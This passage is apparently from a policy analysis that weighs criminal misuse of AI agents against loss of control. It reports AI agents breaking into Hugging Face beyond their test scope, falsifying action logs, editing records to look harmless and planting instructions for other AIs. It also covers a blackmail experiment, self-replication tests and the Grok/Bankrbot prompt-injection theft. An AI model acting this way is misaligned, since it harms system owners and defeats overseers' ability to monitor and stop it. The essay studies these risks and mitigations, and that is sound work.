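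The companies prefer other descriptions. OpenAI says that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, because its models mostly did what the test asked while mistaken about where they were. This description is convenient for Anthropic, because a misconfigured network is easier to fix than a model that disregards limits. It seems fair for the research model that stopped, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued after recognising that the company was real.

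Others have focused on intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the new models were. That seems unlikely, because few companies would seek publicity in a way that risked a criminal investigation. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, and the Australian government set up a task force to consider whether the actions of OpenAI's agent involved a crime.

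"Rogue" can mean either that an agent acted outside its instructions or that it turned against people to pursue its own goals. The first meaning fits the Hugging Face attack, as the agents' own reasoning shows. The evidence doesn't support the second. Anthropic saw no sign in its three incidents of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to pass a test. The term "unauthorised agent action" covers only the first meaning. It also leaves room for blaming the company, just as an employer can be at fault when an employee breaks the rules.

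### What a loss of control would further require

Agents like these would cause a loss of control only if they kept operating after people noticed them and tried to stop them. To do that, they would probably need aims that outlast a single task, the ability to copy themselves and obtain computing power, ways to evade shutdown, and enough skill to defeat determined opponents. The evidence is stronger for some of these four conditions than for others.

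**Aims that persist.** Most agents today stop when their task ends, so people can often outlast them. But a series of short-lived agents can carry on a project that none of them could finish alone, as long as each new one has a reason to take it up. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. AISI's agents also built on what earlier runs had left.

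The agents at OpenAI had a shared reason to cooperate because they were all taking the same test. Agents with unrelated tasks might have less reason to, although the investigators found that many agents shared discoveries without any clear benefit to their own task. Training can also build a lasting tendency into every copy of a model. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply over one training run. A tendency to cheat or to help other agents still falls far short of an aim to escape human control. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask this after such incidents.

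The Hugging Face agents ran programs on dozens of machines belonging to other people, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment and the attack wound down. The investigators could not establish why the agents stopped. To keep running without its developer, an agent would have to copy its model's parameters, a very large file, to suitable computers elsewhere and continue to run the model there.

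The UK AI Security Institute tested the steps in self-replication in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered obtaining money and computing power, copying out a model's parameters, starting the copy on another machine and keeping it running. In 15 of the groups, the best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With only the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to nine. The models could rent computers and get parameters past simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would keep running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

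The test is a useful list of the obstacles, but its results don't reliably show how many of them remain in the real world. Passing the parts separately is easier than completing the whole sequence, and an agent that fails an identity check nine times may alert the company it is trying to deceive. Real developers also guard their parameters better than a simple test set-up does. But the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and the agents of July 2026 were far better at breaking into computers.

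An agent running on an open-weight model would not have to steal the model's parameters, but it would still need computers and a way to pay for them. Some ARTEX users showed one way to meet this need by running agents on stolen accounts to find more accounts, though a person started that operation and benefited from it.

**Evading shutdown.** Agents at OpenAI learned to falsify parts of the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained false entries, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks, but rarely about how to hide from people. Several agreed to experiments they expected to end their own runs, and when Hugging Face withdrew their access, some wrote that they would wait. An agent with a strong general aim of staying in operation would probably have acted differently.

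The British tests provide stronger evidence of evasion. When somebody publicly challenged its code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The blackmail experiment mentioned earlier is also evidence of evasion. Shutting agents down can also be difficult for more mundane reasons. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

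The agents did best before anyone opposed them. At Hugging Face, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Once people or security systems responded, the agents mostly failed. Hugging Face locked them out, the software maintainer rejected the malicious code, and AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it.

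Even so, the attack on Hugging Face had weakened before the lockout, because all its main coordinators had stopped running. AISI says that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. None of the incidents tested agents against a long effort by people who knew what they were dealing with.

Writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". It does seem to be a major warning, given that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack that they described in their own reasoning as out of scope. Whether it will be the last is harder to assess. Smaller warnings have continued, with the Medicare case becoming public a few weeks later, but more capable agents might be better at avoiding notice.

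### Amodei's warning about a swarm

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned in September 2026 about a swarm of agents, which could make several of these conditions easier to meet. Stopping one agent would not stop the others, and each could use what the rest had learned. The agents on OpenAI's message board were a small swarm, and the investigators think that together they reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent probably would not have reached.

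The agents in the swarm duplicated work, sometimes fell into conflict, and acted on confident predictions that turned out to be false. They depended on the same computers, so a single event could stop many of them at once. A swarm spread over machines with different owners would not have this weakness.

In the same month, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for coordination on the speed of AI development. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat. These replies are about how fast companies should go, and are weak evidence of how likely an uncontrollable swarm is. All four men also run companies that compete to develop AI.

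### Multiplying the steps

One way to estimate the chance of a loss of control is to break it into steps and multiply their probabilities. Let A stand for aims that persist, B for copying and computing power, C for evading shutdown and D for success against opponents. The chance that all four come about within some period, say ten years, is:

P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

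A forecaster has to estimate each probability after the first on the assumption that the earlier steps have already happened. Suppose instead, using invented numbers, that the forecaster considers each of the four conditions separately and gives each a 20% chance. Multiplying them gives 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%, about 1 in 600.

This answer is correct only if the conditions are independent, and they probably have causes in common. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the abilities of AI systems get far ahead of the means of controlling them. If that happens, each condition has an 80% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 5% chance. Any single condition still has a 20% chance overall, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. But the chance of all four is now:

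0.2 × 0.8⁴ + 0.8 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.082

That is 8.2%, about 50 times the first answer. The chain gives the same result if the forecaster uses the right values. Once A has happened, abilities are much more likely to have outpaced control, so the chance of B rises from 20% to 65%. The chance of C is then about 79% and the chance of D about 80%, so the product is 0.2 × 0.65 × 0.79 × 0.80, or about 8.2%.

The number of steps can also distort the result. If four steps each have an 80% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 41%. If a forecaster splits each step into three smaller ones and gives each of those 80% too, the chance that all twelve happen falls to 7%, although nothing about the world has changed. To be consistent, he would have to give each smaller step about 93%, and people tend to be reluctant to assign such high probabilities to uncertain events.

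The chain also describes only one route to loss of control. Someone might deliberately release agents and tell them to resist control, and those agents would need no aims of their own. Or people might come to depend so heavily on a system that turning it off would be ruinous, and that system would not need to copy itself anywhere. Suppose each of these two routes has a 1% chance of leading to loss of control, and all three routes are independent. The chance that at least one of them does so is then 1 − 0.9984 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 2.1%. That is about 13 times the original 0.16%, even without any correlation between the four steps in the chain.

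Estimates can also be too high. The early steps may alarm people and make the later ones harder, as when OpenAI cut its research agents off from outside networks after the Hugging Face attack. The chance of D given A, B and C could then be lower than the chance of D alone. A forecaster can also inflate the total by adding one speculative route after another. Two people who agree that each of the four conditions has a 20% chance can still differ fiftyfold on the chance that all four hold, because they disagree about how far the conditions share a cause.

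## Weighing likelihood, severity and the value of extra effort

People who agreed on the chance of a loss of control could still disagree about which threat deserves priority, because that also depends on how much harm each threat would do and how much of that harm extra money could prevent. A large survey of experts in late 2025 offers rough figures for likelihood and severity, but the organisers did not ask what extra effort would achieve.

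### What 272 experts expected by 2030

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the spread of everyone's answers and the written reasons for them, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included professors, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, government policymakers and risk specialists from financial companies. Only nine panelists worked for a leading AI company.

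For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as before, with no new measures aimed at AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the panels varied in size. For instance, 84 experts claimed knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 of misalignment.

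| Category | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 21.0% | 12% | People using AI to make malware or weapons, or to cause mass harm |
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 21.5% | 12% | Abilities such as hacking, deception and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or a malfunction |
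| **Misalignment** | About 17% | 9% | AI systems acting against human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users |

The 17% for misalignment is the 9% that remained plus the eight-point fall that Saeri and colleagues report. The half-point gap between the other two categories is not meaningful because their 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, running from 15.1 to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks and from 16.9 to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities. The intervals show roughly how far the average might have moved with different experts on the panel, but not how close it is to the truth.

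Fraud and scams were a separate category. With mitigations, the chance of catastrophe stayed at 5% or more for all 24 risks and above 10% for five. Fraud was not among those five, so its chance was between 5 and 10%.

The organisers also asked all the experts to pick up to three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities had 21.6%. Fraud was outside the top five, so its share can't have been higher than 21.6%. The trade publication PPC Land gives 18% for misalignment, but it also mistakenly labels the top figure as fraud, so that number may not be reliable. Almost three-quarters of the experts didn't pick even the most popular choice.

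### Why the panel cannot rank the two threats

The figures of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and 17% for loss of control don't clearly put criminal use ahead, because the first category also covers autonomous weapons, biological weapons and hacking by governments. An expert thinking mainly of an engineered pandemic might have given it a high figure without worrying about ransomware at all. Fraud, which is plainly criminal, is in another category.

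The category "dangerous capabilities" includes risks from both criminal use and loss of control. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that it overlaps with weapons and cyberattacks, and give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon. Misalignment is also broader than loss of control. A trading system that pursued the wrong target and lost $100 billion would count as a misalignment catastrophe even if its owners switched it off within an hour.

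The definition of catastrophe causes a bigger problem. In its published instructions, MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to use the highest severity level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so financial loss alone was enough to count as a catastrophe. Ten attacks as costly as NotPetya would reach the same top level as human extinction. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after pilot testing because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

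Two categories with nearly equal percentages can therefore differ greatly in expected harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that the average catastrophe cost $200 billion in the weapons and cyberattacks category and $25 trillion in the misalignment category. The expected harm would be 0.21 × $200 billion, or $42 billion, for the first category and 0.17 × $25 trillion, or about $4.3 trillion, for the second, which is about a hundred times as much.

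The experts also gave their answers before the Cairn and ARTEX campaigns and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, which might have led them to raise their estimates for both threats. Their forecasts stop at 2030, so a loss of control in 2035 would not count.

Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts are not trained forecasters, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate predictions do. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% for a catastrophe by 2030, though they defined a catastrophe as at least 800 million deaths. The experts disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, and for misalignment they had no past cases to go by. In the summary of comments that the panel saw, some thought misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found the risk implausible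 because today's AI systems have no goals of their own. Averaging such different views may produce an estimate that few panel members hold.

The study is more useful for deciding whether to act at all. Saeri and colleagues say that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. Even if the panel's figures are somewhat too high, neither threat looks small enough to ignore while dealing with the other.

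### Comparing expected harm

A calculation with invented figures shows more clearly what the ranking depends on. Suppose that criminals using AI agents will do $250 billion of harm over the next five years, and that a loss of control in the same period would do harm worth $25 trillion. If p is the probability of a loss of control, the two threats have the same expected harm when

p × $25 trillion = $250 billion

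which gives p = 1%. If the probability is higher than that, loss of control is the larger threat, and if it is lower, crime is.

The four-step example in the previous section gave a probability of 0.16% when the steps were independent and 8.2% when they shared a cause. Those figures covered ten years, but even halved they fall on opposite sides of 1%. Two people could therefore agree on every number in this comparison, and on the chance of each step, and still rank the threats differently because they disagree about whether the steps share a cause.

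The $25 trillion figure is just as open to dispute. It equals 2.5 million deaths if we value a life at $10 million. A loss of control that people could reverse by shutting down important networks for some months might cost far less, and one that killed everybody would cost far more.

| Harm from a loss of control (invented) | Probability at which it equals $250 billion of crime | Cut in probability worth $5 billion |
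|---|---|---|
| **$1 trillion**, a costly but reversible loss | 25% | 0.5 percentage points |
| **$25 trillion** | 1% | 0.02 percentage points |
| **$80,000 trillion**, 8 billion lives at $10 million each | 0.0003%, or 1 in 320,000 | 0.000006 percentage points |

As the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* suggests, a large enough potential disaster deserves attention even at a low probability. But the table also shows that the ranking depends heavily on how bad a loss of control is assumed to be. Anyone who equates it with the end of humanity will put it first at almost any probability, while someone who expects a few months of disruption will probably put crime first.

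### What the next billion dollars would buy

A government with an extra billion dollars also needs to know where the money would prevent more harm. Suppose that $1 billion spent against criminals would cut their $250 billion of harm by 2%, which saves $5 billion. To match that, the same sum spent on control would have to cut the probability of a $25 trillion loss by

$5 billion ÷ $25 trillion = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points

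That would be a fall from 1% to 0.98%, for example. If the billion dollars bought only a tenth of that reduction, it would save $500 million and should go to fighting crime. If it bought ten times that reduction, it would save $50 billion and should go to work on control. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, and few people could say with any confidence.

The starting probability does not appear in this calculation, but it affects how plausible the required cut is. If the chance of a loss of control is 10%, the required cut is one five-hundredth of it. At 1% the cut is a fiftieth, and at 0.1% it is a fifth. If the chance is only 0.01%, removing it completely would save only $2.5 billion, and the billion dollars should go to fighting crime however good the research is.

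Measuring the effect of extra effort on crime would be difficult but possible. A government could help some firms with their security and compare their losses with those of similar firms that had to wait. No equivalent trial exists for loss of control. Researchers can measure how often agents exceed their permissions under different safeguards, as OpenAI did when it compared its test conditions with the set-up its customers get. But to estimate how much a safeguard changes the probability of losing control, they would also need to know how much of the danger comes from that behaviour.

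The Delphi study is a poor source for the missing number. Its panel expected mitigations to cut the chance of a misalignment catastrophe by eight percentage points, which is 400 times the 0.02 points in the example, so a programme that achieved this for less than $400 billion would seem to beat spending on crime. However, the panel's catastrophes start at $100 billion, not $25 trillion, and Saeri and colleagues did not give the mitigations a budget. They deliberately kept the description brief, and accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. They also point out that the risks with the highest starting figures had the most room to fall, so a large drop does not necessarily mean that a problem is easy to solve.

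*Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, ranked research areas by multiplying their scores for importance and tractability, with a maximum result of 25. Six of the ten most promising approaches involved better tests for dangerous capabilities. The experts rated eight other areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. A funder who considered only importance would have put much of their money into those eight areas.

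The survey compares research areas only with one another, though, not with the work of catching criminals or repairing servers. A problem that $10 million can't solve might also be solvable with $1 billion. And people who fear a loss of control believe that one problem is thousands of times larger than another, a difference that a score with a maximum of 25 can't show.

The budget can be split between the two threats. The first researchers in a neglected field can take up the easiest problems, so each further sum may achieve less than the one before. Suppose the billion comes in ten portions of $100 million, and each portion spent on crime saves $0.5 billion. The first portion spent on control cuts the probability by 0.01 points, worth $2.5 billion, and each later one achieves half as much as the one before it. Spending the whole budget on either threat then saves about $5 billion, while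 spending three portions on control and seven on crime saves about $7.9 billion, nearly $3 billion more.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from present AI can also magnify other existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. In the example, if fighting crime also reduced the chance of a loss of control by 0.002 points, that would add $500 million to the $5 billion. The paper offers no estimates of such effects and calls for research to quantify them.

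### Losses that nobody can reverse

Since the crucial number is unknown, people often rely on more general reasons to put loss of control first, one of which is that it may be irreversible. A government that spends too little on cybercrime this year will see the damage and can spend more next year, but if it spends too little on keeping control of AI and loses it permanently, it can't correct the mistake. When two threats look equally large, this seems a good reason to favour work on the one that can't be undone.

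A permanent loss is worse than a temporary one mainly because the harm continues, and a careful estimate of severity would include the later years. If an estimate of $25 trillion already counts those years, adding weight because the loss is irreversible counts them twice. The estimate may still omit the value of being able to change course after learning more. That value justifies continuing some research on loss of control even if crime looks like the larger threat today.

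Criminal attacks can also cause irreversible harm. A small firm that goes bankrupt after an attack may never reopen, and nobody can make stolen medical records secret again. The strict definition of loss of control, meanwhile, includes cases where people could regain control, though with extreme difficulty. The argument from irreversibility applies fully only to the permanent cases, so it should be weighed by the probability of those cases alone, which is lower than the probability of loss of control overall.

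### How early the work has to start

A separate reason is that remedies that take a long time to develop have to be started early. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes a modest version of this argument. It cites a 2016 survey in which AI researchers disagreed widely about when machines would reach a high level of intelligence, although most expected it within a century. Given that uncertainty, the paper calls it prudent to direct "some immediate research attention" to the risks.

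The cost of waiting depends on how likely the danger is to arrive during the delay. Spread evenly, a 1% chance over five years is about 0.2% a year. Suppose that a remedy would halve the danger once it was ready, and that starting a year earlier costs an extra $1 billion. A year's delay means one more year without the remedy, and the expected cost of that is

0.2% × ½ × $25 trillion = $25 billion

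On these invented figures, starting early saves five times as much as spending the billion on crime.

The usual objection is that early work may not fit later systems. If there is only a one in five chance that today's research will still apply, the expected saving falls to $5 billion and the advantage over fighting crime disappears. This objection was serious when researchers had to guess what dangerous AI systems would look like. It is weaker now that they can study agents that have broken out of tests, though the agents of 2031 may be quite different.

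Work against crime also has long lead times. Training an experienced incident responder or replacing a hospital's old software takes years, and the security firms that turned victims away this autumn could not hire enough people in a week. Long lead times are therefore a reason to start slow work early on either threat.

### When nobody knows the probability

Some people would say that all these calculations require knowledge that nobody has. They call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people can't agree on the probabilities or even on how to estimate them. One response is to stop multiplying likelihood by severity and guard against the worst outcome, which most people consider to be a permanent loss of control.

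This rule ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is, so anyone who can describe a sufficiently terrible disaster could claim the whole budget. It also gives less support to prioritizing loss of control than it seems to. Criminal misuse has a worst case too, such as using AI to help spread a deadly disease, and someone who judges loss of control by its most extreme form should judge misuse the same way.

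Ignoring small probabilities because nobody can verify them is no safer. Suppose four forecasters put the chance of a loss of control at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Their average is about 2.8%, which makes the expected harm nearly $700 billion, well above the $250 billion from crime. Without the most worried forecaster, the average falls to 0.37% and the expected harm to about $93 billion, so whether crime is the larger threat depends entirely on whether we believe that one person. The Delphi percentages are averages too, so a minority of very worried experts could account for much of the figure for misalignment.

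It is probably better to look for spending that does reasonably well across the whole range of estimates. Someone who thinks the chance is most likely 0.1%, but admits it could be 10%, has a reason to pay for some work on control as insurance, and for better information. The top-ranked approach in *Expert Survey* was forecasting what AI systems will be able to do. This kind of research could show whether the large sums are going to the right place, though it wouldn't stop any break-ins itself.

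### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm

Critics also worry that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from people AI is already hurting. A *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, similarly complain that a few powerful voices dominate a public debate that tends to highlight extreme promises and threats. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether the profession shares those priorities.

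If the critics are right, concern about loss of control leads people to neglect some victims of crime, a harm the calculations above leave out. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds several gaps in the critics' reasoning. In one version of their argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased interest and investment, and the faster development led to more worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did cause the hype, that would not show that people neglected present harms as a result.

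Another version concerns technology executives, who gain prominence by warning about extinction and then argue for self-regulation. The paper is more sympathetic to this version and accepts that resisting regulation in this way could distract from present harms. It also notes that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

The survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found no such distraction among individuals. The researchers decided what people saw, so the result is better evidence than a poll comparing worried people with unworried ones.

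*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the review that reports this result, also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The two claims are compatible. People can worry about a second problem without worrying less about the first, but a regulator with 20 inspectors that assigns five to study loss of control has 15 left for everything else. Finding out whether regulators shift resources in this way would require tracking their budgets and staff time over several years.

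## Where the two threats share causes and where their remedies conflict

Some measures reduce both threats, so a regulator that moves five inspectors from crime to loss of control still gets some protection against crime from their work. An agent needs much the same skill to break into a computer whether a criminal directs it or it strays from its instructions on its own, and it often gets in through the same weaknesses. But some remedies for one threat do little about the other, and a few make the other worse.

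### One skill, whoever sets the goal

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into computer networks partly with The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

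Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported a few weeks later that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished 2 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* then reported 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the gap between 2 and 3 means nothing and the gap between 3 and 6 could partly be luck, but the success on Cooling Tower suggests a real improvement.

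The simulation is easier than most real attacks. The agent starts with access to an undefended network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended organisations once it has access to their networks.

AISI set the goal in these tests and owned the network. The same 32 steps would be a crime if a ransom gang set that goal for somebody else's network, and an unauthorised action if an agent took them to find a missing invoice. Agents resisting shutdown could also use them to seize machines that their operators didn't control.

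A simple formula shows how a rise in skill affects each threat:

successful intrusions = runs × chance that a run becomes an attack × chance that the attack succeeds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals start 10,000 attacks, and that agents given legitimate tasks run 10 million times and try to break into someone's system once in every 100,000 runs, or 100 times in all. If 5% of attempts of either kind succeed, criminals get in 500 times and stray agents 5 times. If better models raise the success rate to 20%, those numbers quadruple to 2,000 and 20, and criminals still get in 100 times as often as stray agents.

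As agents become more skilled, the risk of loss of control may rise more sharply than the risk of criminal use, because agents would have to succeed repeatedly against people trying to stop them. If loss of control required five independent successes in a row, a fourfold increase in the chance of each would multiply the overall chance by 4⁵, or about a thousand, though from a tiny starting point. The increase would be smaller if the successes shared a cause. Still, rising skill probably strengthens the case for work on loss of control more than today's count of break-ins would suggest.

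### Cases that fit neither side neatly

Prompt injection lets an outsider exploit the access someone else has given an agent. In early May 2026, a thief used it to take cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000.

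The thief reportedly posted a message in Morse code, and Grok translated it into plain English in a public reply. The translation included the tag that addresses Bankrbot, an agent that makes cryptocurrency transfers on command. Bankrbot treated the reply as an order and sent the tokens. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* could not check the original message because it had disappeared. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's developer said that an earlier version had ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of attack. The developers lost the block when they rewrote the software and have now restored it.

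The theft was misuse, since a thief set the goal. But it worked because Bankrbot acted on Grok's text without anyone's approval, and the money might have moved just as easily if Grok had written a similar sentence by mistake. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) argues that language models cannot fix the root causes of prompt injection. If so, protection has to come from limits on what the agent may do.

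The outsider can also be another agent. During the British tests in July, AISI found that an agent had, without any person asking it to, planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might read and follow them. An agent that succeeded could recruit systems with access it lacked, so prompt injection could also turn a single stray agent into a group.

A criminal's agent may make decisions that its operator has left open. Unit 42 recovered the record of a session run on 7 May 2026 by the attacker mentioned earlier who directed his agent by chat message. The agent first attacked a program for building AI applications, and found 84 copies of it on the internet. When that failed, it decided the program was a poor target, compared ten families of software and chose a far more popular tool for automating office work. It sampled about 100 of the 25,209 installations it found in China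 and probed roughly 40 of them. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the agent did not get into any of them.

Unit 42 recovered no instructions after the initial task and has not published the wording of that task, so we can only infer that the operator never named the second program or the machines. If he wanted a break-in and didn't mind where, the agent did what he wanted and the case is ordinary misuse. If he had a narrower target in mind, the agent went beyond what he had permitted, as well as acting without its victims' permission.

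The choice may have put him at greater risk, because Unit 42 places him in the Chinese city of Zhuhai, and hackers are usually less likely to be arrested if they avoid targeting companies in their own country. The agent also exposed his tools, passwords and target lists when it started a file server in the wrong folder. Criminals evidently have trouble controlling agents too, and research that made agents more obedient would reduce that trouble.

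An internal AI tool also played a part in the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) traces the attack to June, when an engineer downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. In September a second engineer downloaded malicious code after a fake job interview. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take over the systems of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later they used one colleague's computer and the other's credentials to steal the money.

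The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "compromised internal AI tooling", while ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool. Neither article explains how the hackers abused the tool, so the theft is not evidence of prompt injection. The FBI attributes the theft to a North Korean state group, a charge North Korea denies, so it isn't an ordinary criminal case either. But if the tool could reach the computers of people who controlled the wallets, it could probably also have done serious damage by misreading a task.

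### What each measure does

Limits on an agent's access work much the same way whether a criminal or the agent itself supplied the goal. Filters for harmful requests help mainly when someone makes such a request. The ratings below are judgements based on how each measure works, because there are few reliable measurements of these effects.

| Measure | Misuse | Unauthorised agent action | Loss of control |
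|---|---|---|---|
| **Access limits** (least privilege) | Strong: a stolen password or hijacked agent opens fewer systems | Strong: the agent starts with less that it can damage | Some: agents spread more slowly, but skilled ones may break through |
| **Patching** | Strong against known flaws, weak against new ones | Some: it protects outside systems, but not those the agent may already use | Some: agents find fewer machines to occupy |
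| **Monitoring of agents** | Some: developers can spot abuse of their own services, but not of open-weight models that others run | Strong if somebody can stop the agent in time | Some: it gives early warning, unless the agents can hide |
| **Misuse filters** | Some: they block many requests, but attackers can change models | Some: they catch actions that look like hacking and miss others | Little: an uncontrolled system may run without them |
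| **Containment of tests** | Little: criminals run their agents elsewhere | Strong during tests, none afterwards | Some: it keeps a dangerous model from outside computers while the barrier holds |
| **Alignment training** | Some: it teaches refusal, but obedience also helps criminals | Strong if it works: the agent tries to stray less often | Strong if it works: agents are less likely to resist people |
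| **Protection of model weights** (the parameters) | Some: thieves can't copy a closed model and remove its safeguards | Little: an agent can stray without copying itself | Strong against escape by copying, none once the weights are public |

Patching may become less useful as models get better at finding previously unknown flaws, because owners cannot install a patch that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found such flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. Access limits still help against these attacks because they restrict where an intruder can go next.

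OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. But similar attempts tend to fail together, and OpenAI may close the account first. In Unit 42's case, OpenAI told the researchers that its safeguards had refused the attacker's prohibited requests and that it had disabled an account it linked to him, but he ran his autonomous attacks on DeepSeek.

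The evidence on alignment training is mixed. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test with very hard tasks and tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went for those targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. But on 28 September AISI reported that, in its simulations, Astra was more likely than previous OpenAI models to carry out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others use.

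Both results could be right if Astra learned to respect the kinds of limits OpenAI tested but not others. Astra may also have behaved better when it recognised a test, and OpenAI lists test awareness as a limitation of its results. For now, alignment training seems to be a good way to reduce the number of attempts, but it doesn't seem to justify removing the other barriers.

Protecting a model's parameters from being copied guards against both threats. A criminal who copied a closed model could run it beyond the developer's monitoring, and so could an agent that copied out its own model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's parameters, among OpenAI's new restrictions.

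### Early release helps both sides

Defenders want early access to strong models because an agent that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the system's owner. Wide release gives attackers the same help, so developers have tried to give defenders access first. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic gave the stronger version of Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders.

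The head start lasted only weeks before GPT-5.5 came close. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), another AI-generated summary, says that unauthorised users also got past the access restrictions on Mythos through a contractor.

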